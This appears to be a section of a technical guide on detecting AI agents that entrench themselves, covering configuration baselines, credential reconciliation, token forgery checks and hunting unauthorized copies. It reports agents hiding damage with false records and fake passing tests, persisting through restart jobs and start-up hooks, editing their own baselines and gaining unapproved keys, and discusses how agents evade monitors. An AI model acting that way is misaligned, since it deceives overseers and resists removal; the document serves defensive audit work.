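**Whether the agent disclosed the backup process** is evidence of intent, but silence could simply mean that the agent's weekly summary has no place for such details. Silence is stronger evidence if somebody asked the agent to list every job it had scheduled and it left this one out. Disclosure doesn't prove innocence either, since the agent that proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code did so openly, labeling it temporary diagnostics.

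**False records.** Most auditors would rightly be suspicious if the agent had registered the backup process as a tool for deleting old logs. But agents also produce false records just to appear successful. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) discusses how agents given impossible tasks may take shortcuts and hide the failure behind passing tests. Some false records are plain errors. In another *RepoClean* task, an agent running a Kimi model deleted an interface that the software still needed, then wrote a test, which passed, to confirm that the interface was gone.

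It helps to ask what the false record conceals. The coding assistant that wiped the database was hiding damage it had already done, and the lie did not help it stay in the system. A false label on a process that restarts the agent hides a mechanism that is still active. In both cases, the operator should stop relying on the agent's own records, whatever the explanation.

If a backup process reappears after staff delete it, the agent may have rebuilt it, an engineer may have restored it from an earlier backup, or the deletion may have been incomplete. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incomplete clean-up after an agent made unauthorized changes. By eighteen hours after the incident, a second agent responsible for oversight had removed the main software package, and the first agent had acknowledged a new rule against modifying the system. But 107 directories and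 a corrupted registry remained, and nobody noticed them until a full review, completed by the third day. An engineer who found one of the directories before then could have wrongly concluded that the agent had broken the new rule.

When a change reappears after staff remove it, ruling out an ordinary cause requires a list of exactly what they removed and a log showing what created the new copy. If the agent makes the change again after a complete removal and a clear instruction not to, that is much stronger evidence of deliberate entrenchment. OpenAI's agents came close to doing this in July when they built new message boards on a freshly installed server, though they were still trying to finish their tasks.

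Repetition across sites adds little evidence of deliberate entrenchment when every site uses the same model and instructions, because the same mistake can recur at each one. In one *InfraBench* task, a marker left over from the incident was still there in almost every recorded trial, and only 1 of 54 clean-up checks passed. If the distributor's agent had added the same process at 40 depots, the 40 copies would therefore be close to a single piece of evidence, even though they might look like a campaign. Repetition is stronger evidence when the instructions and tools differ between sites, and it would be stronger still if the process appeared mainly at depots that had announced plans to replace the agent.

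Nobody has measured how often these features occur in entrenched and ordinary systems, so an auditor can't yet apply Bayes' rule with measured probabilities. For now, the best approach is to combine features that have different innocent explanations. An engineer's habits could explain a process that restarts only the agent, a badly worded question could explain its absence from a list, and an incomplete clean-up could explain its return. All three explanations are unlikely to hold for the same process.

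### Intent or effect

One could argue that auditors should have to establish intent before they call something entrenchment. Knowing the intent is useful because an agent that deliberately made itself harder to remove will probably try again somewhere nobody has checked, while one that made a mistake may only need clearer instructions. If the cause lies in the model, the supplier and its other customers also need to know.

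Intent is a very demanding standard, though, and a company that waited for proof of it would almost never act. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) counts behaviour as scheming only if it is misaligned, covert and strategic. Auditors may find evidence of concealment and multi-step planning, but a misaligned objective leaves no trace of its own. One of the experts interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that goals cannot be detected and only behaviour can be observed. Another pointed out that scientists have not established whether current AI systems have goals in the way people do. Even the investigators of the July intrusion, who had the agents' written reasoning, reached only tentative conclusions about motive.

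The opposite position is that auditors should act whenever an agent is hard to remove, whatever the reason. If the planners need two weeks to take over the schedule, the shift manager has the same problem whether an agent, a supplier or a careless colleague is responsible. The company can measure that time and work to reduce it. But useful agents tend to be hard to remove, so a strict rule would fall hardest on the best ones. It could also leave the cause in place, so that an operator who repairs the spreadsheet format without asking who changed it may have to repair it again.

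These positions conflict less if the company decides on each response separately. A response is worthwhile when the probability of entrenchment, multiplied by the staff time the response would save, is greater than the staff time it takes. Suppose that undetected entrenchment would eventually take up 1,000 hours of the distributor's staff time, and that either of two responses would prevent the whole loss. Tracing and revoking an unexplained key takes 2 hours, so it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2 per cent. Suspending the agent takes 200 hours, so the probability must be above 20 per cent. A single sign puts the probability at 1.6 per cent, which is high enough to justify revoking the key but far too low to justify suspending the agent.

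*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses a similar dilemma. When few users are hackers, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

The company should decide what to repair based on how hard each change is to remove, because a broken fallback is a problem whether or not it was deliberate. It should decide how much access the agent keeps based on evidence about who made the change and whether the task needed it. Intent matters mainly for what the company tells its supplier, and a report of the facts is usually enough.

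### An agent that looks normal

All of this assumes that entrenchment leaves something to notice, but Bollinger and colleagues object that a capable agent "needs only to look normal". Their interviewees expected such an agent to keep office hours and work through approved tools. One security engineer, describing years of attempts to flag anomalous behaviour automatically, said "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written descriptions of known threats had worked better, but there are hardly any confirmed cases of entrenchment on which to base such descriptions. An agent may also escape notice without trying, because people tend to check its work less carefully as it proves useful.

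The objection is strong against looking for unusual behaviour, and data on machine identities support it. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) tracked the permissions of machine identities in one large organisation's Microsoft cloud. Of the identities that appeared after the study began, 99.2 per cent ended up with the same permission profile as identities present from the start. A new key with ordinary permissions is therefore unlikely to stand out in such a system.

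But access can look normal without being approved. If the distributor's register lists eight keys for the agent and a ninth one works, the ninth is unapproved, however ordinary its permissions are. Canale and Soulis likewise say that what matters with unapproved agents is whether the organisation has authorised the tool, which can't be determined from its behaviour. This check is only as reliable as the register, and the evidence on forgotten accounts suggests that many registers are poor.

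The disruption from removing an agent is also harder to disguise than the agent's behaviour. However innocent each change looks, a service that depends on the agent will stop or slow down when staff switch the agent off. A short test can still miss some dependent services, such as a report that runs only at the end of the month.

It is some comfort that routine monitoring could have caught every case in METR's catalogue, but the catalogue can't include agents that nobody noticed.

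The hardest case is an agent that makes only changes its task can justify, gets approval for them and describes them truthfully, yet becomes very hard to remove. Most of that difficulty would count as ordinary integration under the definition used here, even if the agent preferred to be hard to remove. An auditor would have little chance of proving deliberate entrenchment, but the company could still train its planners to produce the schedule without the agent.

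## Comparing the live system with its approved configuration

Reviewers can spot an extra working key only if they have a list of the approved ones. Configuration monitoring extends that comparison to software versions, settings, scheduled jobs and network routes. It can catch an unapproved change even when the change looks ordinary, but only if the baseline is accurate and the agent cannot edit it.

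### The comparison, step by step

Staff begin by recording the baseline: the software each system should run, its settings, its network connections, its scheduled jobs and the accounts that may use it. Ideally they do this before the agent arrives, because a baseline recorded a year later would include whatever the agent had changed by then. A collector, which is a program with its own read-only access, gathers the same facts from the live system. Another program compares the two lists and removes every difference that an approved change accounts for:

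unexplained differences = (items only in the live system + items only in the baseline) − differences that match an approved change

A changed setting counts as both a missing item (the old value) and a new item (the new value). Someone then investigates the remaining differences. Missing items deserve as much attention as new ones, because an agent can make itself harder to remove by deleting something, such as the file that planners would need to take over its work.

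A loose rule for matching differences to change requests might close any difference on a service that had an approved request open that day. An agent with permission to change one inspection interval could then change six other settings and have those differences closed too. A strict rule requires the request to name the setting, its new value and the period, and requires approval from someone other than whoever made the change. This leaves more differences to investigate, many of them from engineers who fixed something at night and forgot to record it.

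Many organisations keep their baseline as code, in a shared repository of text files that describe the servers, networks and permissions. A tool builds the live system from these files and can list where the two differ, but it generally checks only the resources it manages. If an agent starts a server directly through the cloud provider's control panel, no file describes that server, so the tool has nothing to compare it with. To find such servers, staff have to get the provider's full list of resources and subtract everything the code describes.

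For individual files, monitoring software stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so a mismatch reliably shows that the file changed, though not who changed it or why. Hashes suit programs and settings files but are of little use for databases and logs, which change all the time.

Suppose that every night the electricity distributor compares the 25 services its agent may configure with their approved configurations. One night it finds 60 differences, and approved requests account for 52 of them. Of the other eight, five come from a supplier's update and unrecorded repairs. The table shows the remaining three, along with two differences that the software closed.

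| Item | Baseline | Live system | Approved request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the meter-reading store | 8 GB | 16 GB | Yes, from an engineer | Closed |
| Jobs that start the agent | 5 | 6 | None | Escalated |
| Weekly schedule file | Spreadsheet | A format the planners can't open | None | Escalated |
| Change log for the work-order program | On | Off | None | Escalated |
| Source of crews' work orders | Planning database | The agent's output | Yes, from the agent | Closed |

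The company can reverse the new file format in a few minutes the next morning, but if nobody noticed it for a year, it might delay the planners by two weeks when they had to take over. The agent may have switched off the log only to save space, but staff should switch it back on before asking why, because they are losing evidence while it is off.

In the last row, the agent asked to become the source of the work orders and an engineer agreed. The software correctly closed the difference, but the company now has another dependency on the agent. Finding a series of such approved changes requires a different method, in which they are examined together.

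If each of the eight unexplained differences takes 20 minutes to investigate, the distributor spends nearly three hours a night on them. Recording repairs and supplier updates properly would cut that to one hour and make staff less likely to start ignoring the results.

### What the rules require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists security controls for federal agencies in its Special Publication 800-53. Control CM-2 requires agencies to keep a current, documented baseline configuration, CM-3 requires them to review and approve changes, and CM-5 requires them to restrict who can make changes. NIST lets each organisation decide how often to review its baseline. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), published by NIST as SP 800-128, explains how to put these controls into practice.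 According to a summary by the Missouri Office of Administration, monitoring under the guide should find undocumented components, misconfigurations, vulnerabilities and unauthorized changes.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes CIP-010, a grid standard that is binding on the companies it covers. Version 4 requires a baseline of operating systems, installed software, network ports and security patches. For the systems with the greatest potential impact on the grid, companies must check for changes to that baseline at least once every 35 days.

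NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (CIP-010-5) keeps the 35-day period but drops the required baseline. Companies must instead authorise any change that alters how a cyber security control behaves, and monitor seven areas for unauthorised changes, including installed software, login methods, logging settings and whether accounts are enabled. The US energy regulator, FERC, approved the new version in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). NERC had argued that a baseline alone doesn't suit virtual machines, which are software versions of computers that don't stay on one server. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026), so companies could adopt the new version from late November, before it becomes compulsory in 2028.

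The added attention to logs and accounts should help with unexplained access, but neither version helps much with dependencies. Making the agent the source of work orders doesn't change a security control, software version or network port.

Under CIP-010-5, a record that authorises a system to automate changes also counts as evidence of authorisation. That is sensible for a program that installs patches the same way every time, but much less reassuring for an agent that decides what to change, because a single approval could cover changes the approver never considered.

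Companies may also depart from the monitoring rule where a system cannot meet it, as long as they find an equally effective alternative. FERC was concerned that they could use this exception without telling anyone, and ordered NERC to set clear criteria and require reports.

The distributor's planning agent would probably fall outside the standard. CIP-010-5 covers distribution companies only for certain equipment, such as systems that automatically cut off 300 megawatts or more of demand to protect the grid. The company could still use the 35-day interval, but it would be a poor choice for settings that an agent can edit. If changes happen at random times, a check every 35 days finds them after about 17 days on average. It also misses any change that the agent makes and reverses between checks. For comparison, InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised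 42 Packages* (2026) describes an attack that published 84 malicious software versions in six minutes.

### When the agent can edit the baseline

If an agent can edit the baseline, it can make its own change look approved. Suppose the distributor keeps its settings in a repository and the agent is allowed to edit the files there. The agent adds a sixth job to the files, and the deployment tool creates the job. The nightly comparison finds no difference, because drift detection only catches changes that bypass the repository.

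Some tools also correct drift automatically. An engineer who deletes the sixth job by hand may find it running again an hour later because the tool restored it to match the altered baseline. The engineer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent had rebuilt the job. Staff can also approve a change by accident when they update the baseline by copying the live system, since the copy includes any changes they failed to notice.

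Once an agent can write to the repository, the company depends on somebody reviewing its changes. The best evidence on how often people review changes comes from open-source projects. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, examined 26,999 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Six kinds of AI agent wrote 24,425 of them, and human developers wrote the rest. All dated from June and July 2025 and had been merged by the end of August.

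About 4.5 per cent of the agents' requests changed both the application and the files used to build, test or deploy it. Soualhi and Suleiman compared these with application-only requests from the same agent, matched on size, programming language, location in the project and whether they touched tests. They found matches for 687 requests in one dataset and 80 in another, and for 79 requests by human developers. They then counted silent merges, in which nobody but the author had left a comment or review.

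| Who wrote the requests | Silent merges, application only | Silent merges, application and deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, larger dataset (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, smaller dataset (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Human developers (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Between 43.1 and 56.2 per cent of the agents' combined changes merged without visible human review, typically in about half an hour. Changes to deployment files were slightly less likely to merge this way in the larger dataset. They appeared more likely to do so in the smaller dataset, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Among contributors with no formal role in a project, 82.7 per cent of human requests received a review, compared with 63.6 per cent of agent requests.

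Most of the combined requests changed the automated pipeline that builds and tests the software. A request that rewrites its own tests can pass them without proving anything, which Soualhi and Suleiman call a circular verification failure. An agent creates the same problem when it edits both a setting and its baseline.

A developer who asked an agent for a change may have checked it carefully and merged it without comment, so a silent merge doesn't prove that nobody read the change. The figures also leave out rejected requests, and the larger dataset was missing 94.5 per cent of the records for one agent, Claude Code. The agents studied are now more than a year old. Soualhi and Suleiman caution that their findings may not apply to companies with dedicated reliability teams. An electricity distributor ought to review more than an open-source project does, but it would have to count its own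 silent merges to find out whether it does.

### Agent settings and start-up hooks

An agent's own settings files hold the instructions it loads, the tools it may use and often hooks, which are commands that run automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. A baseline that lists only servers and software versions will omit these files.

Attackers used such files in May 2026. They took over one maintainer's account on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and on 19 May published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits Hundreds of npm Packages in AntV Ecosystem*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes how the malware stayed on developers' machines. It added a hook to a coding agent's settings and a similar task to a code editor's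 settings. These ran the malware again when an agent session started or someone opened the project folder, and the malware then copied the same entries into other projects on the machine. Carlsen-Phelan's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reported that the hooks ran with full permissions and no visible output. If a developer removed the bad package but missed the hooks, the malware could still run again.

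This was ordinary malware that no agent decided to install, but an agent can often write to the same files. Matsuoka reviews a laboratory experiment in which a hostile message led agents to put instructions into their own start-up files. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Warnings in the agents' prompts reduced the attack's overall success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent, whereas a sandbox that stopped agents from writing to the host machine's configuration reduced it to zero. Blocking the harmful command wasn't enough, because the start-up entry remained and could do damage later if the agent gained more permissions.

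The distributor should therefore include start-up instructions, hooks, plugins and tool lists in its baseline, and check them whenever they change. The agent's stored memory is harder to monitor because it is meant to change daily, so a hash check would raise an alarm every day. Matsuoka suggests quarantining a suspect memory and rebuilding it from records whose origin is known.

Labels on a change are weak evidence that anyone approved it. The SANS Internet Storm Center noted that 42 of the malicious npm packages displayed fake verification badges. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a related attack that changed five repositories within 49 seconds. Every change was made under the name of an automation account and labelled as a routine update. Staff who check the approver's own records instead of the label will not be fooled by either trick.

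### Protecting the baseline and its costs

The most direct remedy is to give the agent read-only access to the baseline. The agent can still propose changes, but a separate account applies them. The restriction has to be enforced outside the agent because, as Matsuoka points out, a rule in a prompt or settings file that the agent can alter is not a real boundary. The approval records and the comparison software need the same protection.

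The comparison software can also be wrong when nothing has interfered with it. WECC's *CIP-010-4 Controls Guidance and Compliance Failure Points*, from the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America, includes questions for companies about how they check that their baseline tools are accurate and what those tools leave out. One easy check is to make a harmless change on purpose and see whether it appears in the next comparison.

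Separate approval takes time. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that at least one person other than the author approve any change to sensitive deployment folders, with automatic merging switched off. In their data, the combined requests that people reviewed took a median of 49.8 hours to merge in the larger dataset and 15.6 hours in the smaller one. But only 9 to 10 per cent of the agents' requests changed deployment files, so most of their work could continue at its usual speed.

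The distributor would save less this way because editing settings is its agent's job. If the agent proposed 30 changes a week and each took ten minutes to review, an engineer would spend five hours a week on them. The reviewer should read the changed lines rather than rely on the agent's summary, which may leave something out. Engineers will need a way to make emergency repairs before getting approval, but the agent's account should not be able to bypass approval.

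An append-only log lets programs add entries but not edit or delete them. It can show a change that the agent made and reversed between two comparisons. To make tampering evident, the logging software can calculate a hash for each entry that also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the hash function. Altering an old entry changes its hash and every later one, but someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. Staff therefore need to keep the log, or at least regular copies of its latest hash, on a system the agent can't reach. SP 800-53 includes this separation as an enhancement to AU-9, its control on protecting logs.

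A tamper-evident log can still contain entries that were false from the start, as some transcripts of OpenAI's agents did. The log should therefore come from the database or server that the agent acted on. Storing logs is usually inexpensive, but they can contain passwords and customer data, so the company has to protect them. CIP-010-5 requires companies to keep their compliance evidence for three years.

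If staff can no longer trust a system, they can rebuild it from a trusted source instead of looking for every change. Rebuilding removes undiscovered changes too, but it interrupts the service and can destroy evidence unless somebody copies the old system first. If each rebuild took three hours, the distributor's 25 services would take 75 hours of work. Staff would also have to replace the agent's hooks, plugins and memory, and change every credential it could reach. Even then, the problem can return if the agent keeps the same task and permissions, as OpenAI found two days after installing its new server.

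The source also has to be clean, which rules out any backup made after the agent's change. An official release can be compromised too. Matsuoka reports that in July 2025 an attacker used a credential with excessive permissions to insert a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, and that only a syntax error stopped it from running. CIP-010-5 requires companies to verify the source and integrity of software before they install it, where the supplier provides a way to do so. The compromised release would probably have passed this check, because it came from Amazon. Staff can keep an older release that has run without trouble as an alternative, but it would lack the latest security fixes.

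## Tracing credentials that nobody can explain

After removing an agent, a company has to replace every credential the agent could use, so it needs to know which ones exist. Drift detection finds unapproved keys only on the systems it covers, and a working key may belong to a database, cloud provider or supplier's platform that it doesn't cover. So staff have to collect the credentials from all these places and find out who owns each one, what it is for, how it was created and when it was last used.

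### How an agent comes to hold a credential

An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request, much like a password. A certificate is paired with a private key, which the program can prove it holds without sending it. A service account is an identity for software, with its own permissions and often several keys. A token is a temporary credential that an issuer, such as the company's login server, signs and sends to a program that has already identified itself.

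An API key does not prove who is using it. NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) points out that any person or program that obtains the key can use it, and that the same is true of many tokens. People often leave keys and tokens in settings files, notes and logs, where an agent may come across them during ordinary work.

An agent normally gets its first credentials from the engineer who sets it up, and may request more later. It can also inherit them. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the security company Wiz found that Amazon's coding assistant automatically loaded tool settings from any project a developer opened, which in some set-ups gave the agent all the developer's access to Amazon's cloud. Other agents find credentials, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

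An agent that isn't allowed to create credentials can still get another program to create them. The electricity distributor's agent can't issue credentials, but if it adds a service account to the settings files, the deployment tool creates the account, just as it would create a scheduled job. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them.

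### Matching each credential to a record

Reconciliation compares the credentials that exist with the records that should explain them:

1. Get a full list of credentials from every issuer, including cloud providers, databases, the login server and suppliers' platforms, and remove duplicates.
2. Look up each credential's owner in the current staff list and its purpose in the list of services.
3. Find the event that created it in the issuer's log, and its last use in the logs of the systems that accept it.
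4. Investigate every credential for which any of these lookups fails.

The table illustrates this with invented figures for the distributor's 1,200 credentials. Each credential appears only at the first check it fails.

| Check | Fail here | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| On an issuer's list | – | 1,200 |
| Owner is a current employee or team | 84 | 1,116 |
| Purpose matches a service that still runs | 40 | 1,076 |
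| A log shows what created it | 66 | 1,010 |
| Used in the past year | 50 | 960 |

Suppose that 110 of the 240 credentials that failed have not been used for a year. Staff should check these against the fallback procedures before disabling any, because a key for a backup system can go unused for years and still be essential in an emergency. Disabling a credential takes about five minutes, and staff should hold off deleting it in case something breaks.

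Another 112 are in use, and a team claims each one when asked. That takes perhaps 20 minutes per credential. The team should have to name the program that uses the credential, since people may claim one just to avoid an outage. The last 18 are in use, but nobody claims them. At two hours each, they bring the total to about 83 hours, or two weeks' work for one person.

Most issuers display a credential's creation date even when the log of who created it is gone. Here the dates show that 15 of the 18 credentials are older than the agent, so it can't have created them, though it may have found one since. Of the other three, one came from a supplier's installer, one from an engineer's abandoned test, and one from the deployment tool.

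Many companies would find this harder. Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure* describes a survey in which nearly half of the organisations had more than 100 machine identities for each human one. Only 12 per cent of respondents reported automating the management of machine identities from creation to removal. At 100 machine identities per employee, a company with 500 employees would have 50,000. If a fifth of them failed a check, as in the example, investigating those at the same average speed would take more than 3,400 hours.

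### What the creation record shows

The distributor's investigator now has one key to explain, and has to combine several records to do it.

| Question | Answer from the records |
|---|---|
| Which identity created the key? | The deployment tool, at 02:10 on 14 March |
| Whose change led to it? | The agent's, merged at 02:04 |
| Who approved the change? | An engineer, under the title "Update report settings" |
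| What can the key do? | Read and write all 40 tables in the planning database |
| What does the agent's task need? | To read two of them |
| When does the key expire? | Never |

The issuer's log contains only the first of these answers, so an investigator who stopped there would attribute the key to routine automation. To link the key to the agent, the investigator has to match the tool's log with the history of the settings files. This is much easier if the tool attaches the relevant change number to every credential it creates.

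The investigator can then compare what the key allows with what the task requires:

excess scope = permissions granted − permissions the task needs

A credential that can read and write 40 tables has 80 permissions, so if the task needs only two, 78 are excess. That excess doesn't prove bad intent, because engineers often grant overly broad access when it is quicker than working out the minimum. The minimum is even harder to work out for an agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft that NIST published for comment, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set it when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. Usage logs help, although a permission unused since January may still be needed for the annual accounts.

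The missing expiry date is probably better evidence here, because all eight of the agent's approved keys have one. The engineer's approval is weak evidence that they knew they were approving a key. The request's title did not mention one, and NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. The investigator should ask the engineer whether they knew.

Creation records are less useful when an agent works under an employee's account. The log then shows the employee's name and, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out, can't show whether the employee or the agent took the action. Also, if a company keeps its logs for only a year, even legitimate keys older than that will fail the creation check, which could explain most of the 66 failures above. Copying the creation record into the credential register avoids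 this.

### Credentials that create other credentials

Suppose an agent uses key A to create a service account with key B. It then uses B to obtain a token and to open an account on a supplier's platform, which issues key C. B, C and the token may all still work after staff revoke A.

Issuers often have a good reason to keep B valid. A billing service, for example, should keep running after the engineer who set it up leaves and the company closes their account. The issuer therefore treats B as a separate credential and may not record that A created it.

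Tokens can keep working after a revocation because many services check only the issuer's signature and the expiry time, which is faster than contacting the issuer for every request. A 12-hour token issued five minutes before the revocation would keep working for almost 12 hours afterward. Some services also check permissions only when a program starts and keep relying on that result. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a customer support agent that continues to use cached permissions after an attacker has compromised one of its components.

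To find the whole chain, an investigator starts with the credentials known to belong to the agent and adds everything created with them, then everything created with those, until a round adds nothing new:

D₀ = the agent's known credentials

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ + every credential created using one in Dₙ

If staff revoke C while B still works, the agent can use B to get a replacement. They should first stop everything in the chain from creating credentials, then revoke the whole set, and finally search again for anything created in the meantime.

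This search depends on every issuer recording the credential used for each request, and chains of agents often break that record. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that existing methods can handle one program acting for another but don't fully cover an agent that delegates to a second agent, which then calls a third. The record of who authorised what can fragment in such a chain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend letting agents delegate without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and the system records the whole chain. NIST's post describes a proposed standard, Transaction Tokens, that would pass the original authorisation along the chain and narrow it at each step.

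### Credentials that no list contains

Reconciliation can't detect a copied credential if the original is legitimate, because copying doesn't create a new entry. If six programs share a database key with a known owner, a purpose, a creation record and recent use, the key passes every check even when the agent has become a seventh user. To find the extra user, staff need a list of the machines that should be using the key and a log of the ones that do. Giving each program its own key is better but takes more work.

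External services are harder to cover. An agent with an email address and a web browser might be able to open an account with an outside storage provider, and none of the company's credential issuers would have a record of it. Confirmation emails, card payments and outgoing network traffic can reveal such accounts, though a free account that the agent uses through an approved web connection could still go undetected.

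A stolen signing key is probably the most serious gap because, as at Hugging Face, the issuer has no record of the tokens made with it. Human attackers were forging tokens years earlier. ExecutiveGov reports that attackers in the 2020 SolarWinds compromise forged signed login statements to get past multi-factor authentication, and that foreign attackers in another case used forged tokens to enter email systems at several US federal agencies. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with.

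The company can still look for forged tokens where they are used. If each token carries a unique number, staff can compare the tokens that services accepted with those the issuer recorded:

unmatched tokens = tokens accepted − tokens issued

Imperfect logs can easily ruin this check. Suppose the distributor's services accept 50,000 genuine tokens a day and the issuer's log loses one record in a thousand. Each day, 50 genuine tokens would then have no matching record. If the services also accepted five forged tokens a day, only about 9 per cent of the unmatched tokens would be forged. If the log lost one record in 100,000 instead, about 91 per cent of them would be forged.

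Another protection ties a token to a private key that only its rightful holder has, so a stolen token is useless without that key. NIST recommends this method, called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, for both people and software. It does not protect against a stolen signing key, because the thief can use that key to make new tokens.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organisations to refuse any agent or key that is missing from a trusted register. This rule would have blocked the distributor's unexplained key at its first use, months before anyone reconciled the lists. It would also block every legitimate key that somebody forgot to register, so the distributor should first spend a few weeks only logging what it would refuse.

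All these checks need logs that go back far enough. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, notes that a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. A company that kept its access logs for only 30 days would by then have had none left from either incident.

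### Rotation as a test

Rotation means replacing a secret and then disabling the old one. Companies do it mainly to limit how long a stolen secret remains useful. If a company rotates a secret every 90 days and a thief is equally likely to copy it on any day, the copy works for 45 days on average. Rotation also shows who depends on the secret, because once the known users have switched to the new one, anything still using the old one is a user that nobody recorded.

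Suppose the distributor's records list six programs that use the planning database's password. An engineer creates a second password, gives it to those six and leaves the old one working so that nothing is interrupted. If the records are complete, use of the old password should stop, but the logs show two other programs still using it. One is a monthly report that a former employee wrote, and the other is a process that the agent set up.

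The engineer then disables the old password on a weekday morning, when people are available to restore it, and deletes it later if nothing has failed. An overlap of 35 days would catch monthly jobs but not annual ones, so a job that runs at the end of the financial year may occasionally fail.

The rotation test misses any program that collects the new secret automatically. Many companies keep their secrets in a vault, a program that supplies them on request, and an agent with access to the vault will get the new secret just as other users do. Staff can find these programs in the vault's log, which records who requested the secret. Rotation also doesn't revoke any separate credential that the agent created with the old one, so staff still have to trace the chain of credentials.

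Rotating a signing key can defeat forged tokens that nobody has found. Once every service stops trusting the old key, all tokens signed with it fail, including the genuine ones, and programs have to log in again. If one service still accepts the old key, forged tokens still work there. Galluzzo advises making sure that old keys are fully invalidated and destroyed after rotation.

Many companies rotate keys too rarely to learn much from doing so. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, reporting on a 2026 survey by the training company SANS, says that businesses leave high-privilege keys unchanged for months or years. Fear of an outage is a plausible reason. But if nobody dares change a key because nobody knows what would break, the company already can't measure how much disruption removing it would cause.

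### Standing access and official guidance

Standing access stays active even when nobody needs it. The alternative, just-in-time access, grants a permission when a task starts and withdraws it when the task ends. If standing access is normal in a company, a key that works all the time is hardly suspicious.

The available figures suggest that always-on privileged access is normal, but they come from companies that sell software to control it. CyberArk, one such company, surveyed 500 US security practitioners. O'Reilly reports that only 1 per cent had fully adopted just-in-time access, and that 91 per cent said at least half of their privileged access was always on. The 91 per cent figure covers access by people as well as machines. In CyberArk's announcement, reproduced in Security MEA's *Only 1% of Organizations Have Adopted Just-in-Time Privileged Access*, 63 per cent also said that employees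 bypass controls to work faster.

Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), from another vendor of access controls, is more relevant because it covers software and AI agents. According to O'Reilly, 74 per cent of organisations said such software and agents need standing access to meet uptime expectations, and 59 per cent said they had no workable alternative. Long-lived credentials were about twice as common as just-in-time authorisation, at 34 and 16 per cent. These figures come from managers' answers to a questionnaire, and a count of working keys without an owner would be far more useful to an auditor.

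Government guidance in 2026 has moved firmly against standing access for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own identity and keys, with credentials that expire when the job is done. In an August post, NIST also says agents should have their own identifiers and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them, and warns against giving them employees' credentials.

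NIST is less definite about how to do this. In the February draft, Booth and colleagues propose a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, and ask the public how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys and how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf. NIST received more than 600 responses, and in October it published ten principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles would make every agent traceable to whoever launched it and keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

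In October, NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA published separate guidance on incidents during the training and testing of agents. It advises organisations to map and restrict the ways an agent could keep or regain access, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Mitiga executive objects that the monitoring recommended in the guidance covers the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but leaves out identities and tokens. Mitiga has a commercial interest in saying so, but the distributor's unexplained key supports the objection, because the key's clearest traces are in the deployment tool's log and the database's list of accounts.

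Short-lived credentials would remove many of the old keys that slow reconciliation. They would not help much against an agent that can keep requesting new ones, so auditors would need to look most closely at the accounts and tools that can issue credentials. At the distributor, these include the deployment tool, whose settings the agent can edit.

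## Finding unauthorized copies through cloud inventory and compute accounting

After tracing an agent's credentials, staff also have to look for copies of the agent that could use them. An inventory lists everything the company runs or stores and compares it with what the company has approved, so it can find even an idle copy. Compute accounting compares the computing the company pays for with the computing its approved work explains, which can reveal a copy on a machine that is missing from every list.

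### What counts as a copy

A copy may contain only some of an agent's parts. The largest part is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, and sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours. The copy then needs several accelerator chips to run.

A new process that calls a hosted model is far smaller. It can be a script of a few dozen lines with a key and a network connection, because the model runs on the supplier's computers. A dormant image, which is a stored snapshot of a machine, uses no processor time until a working copy is started from it.

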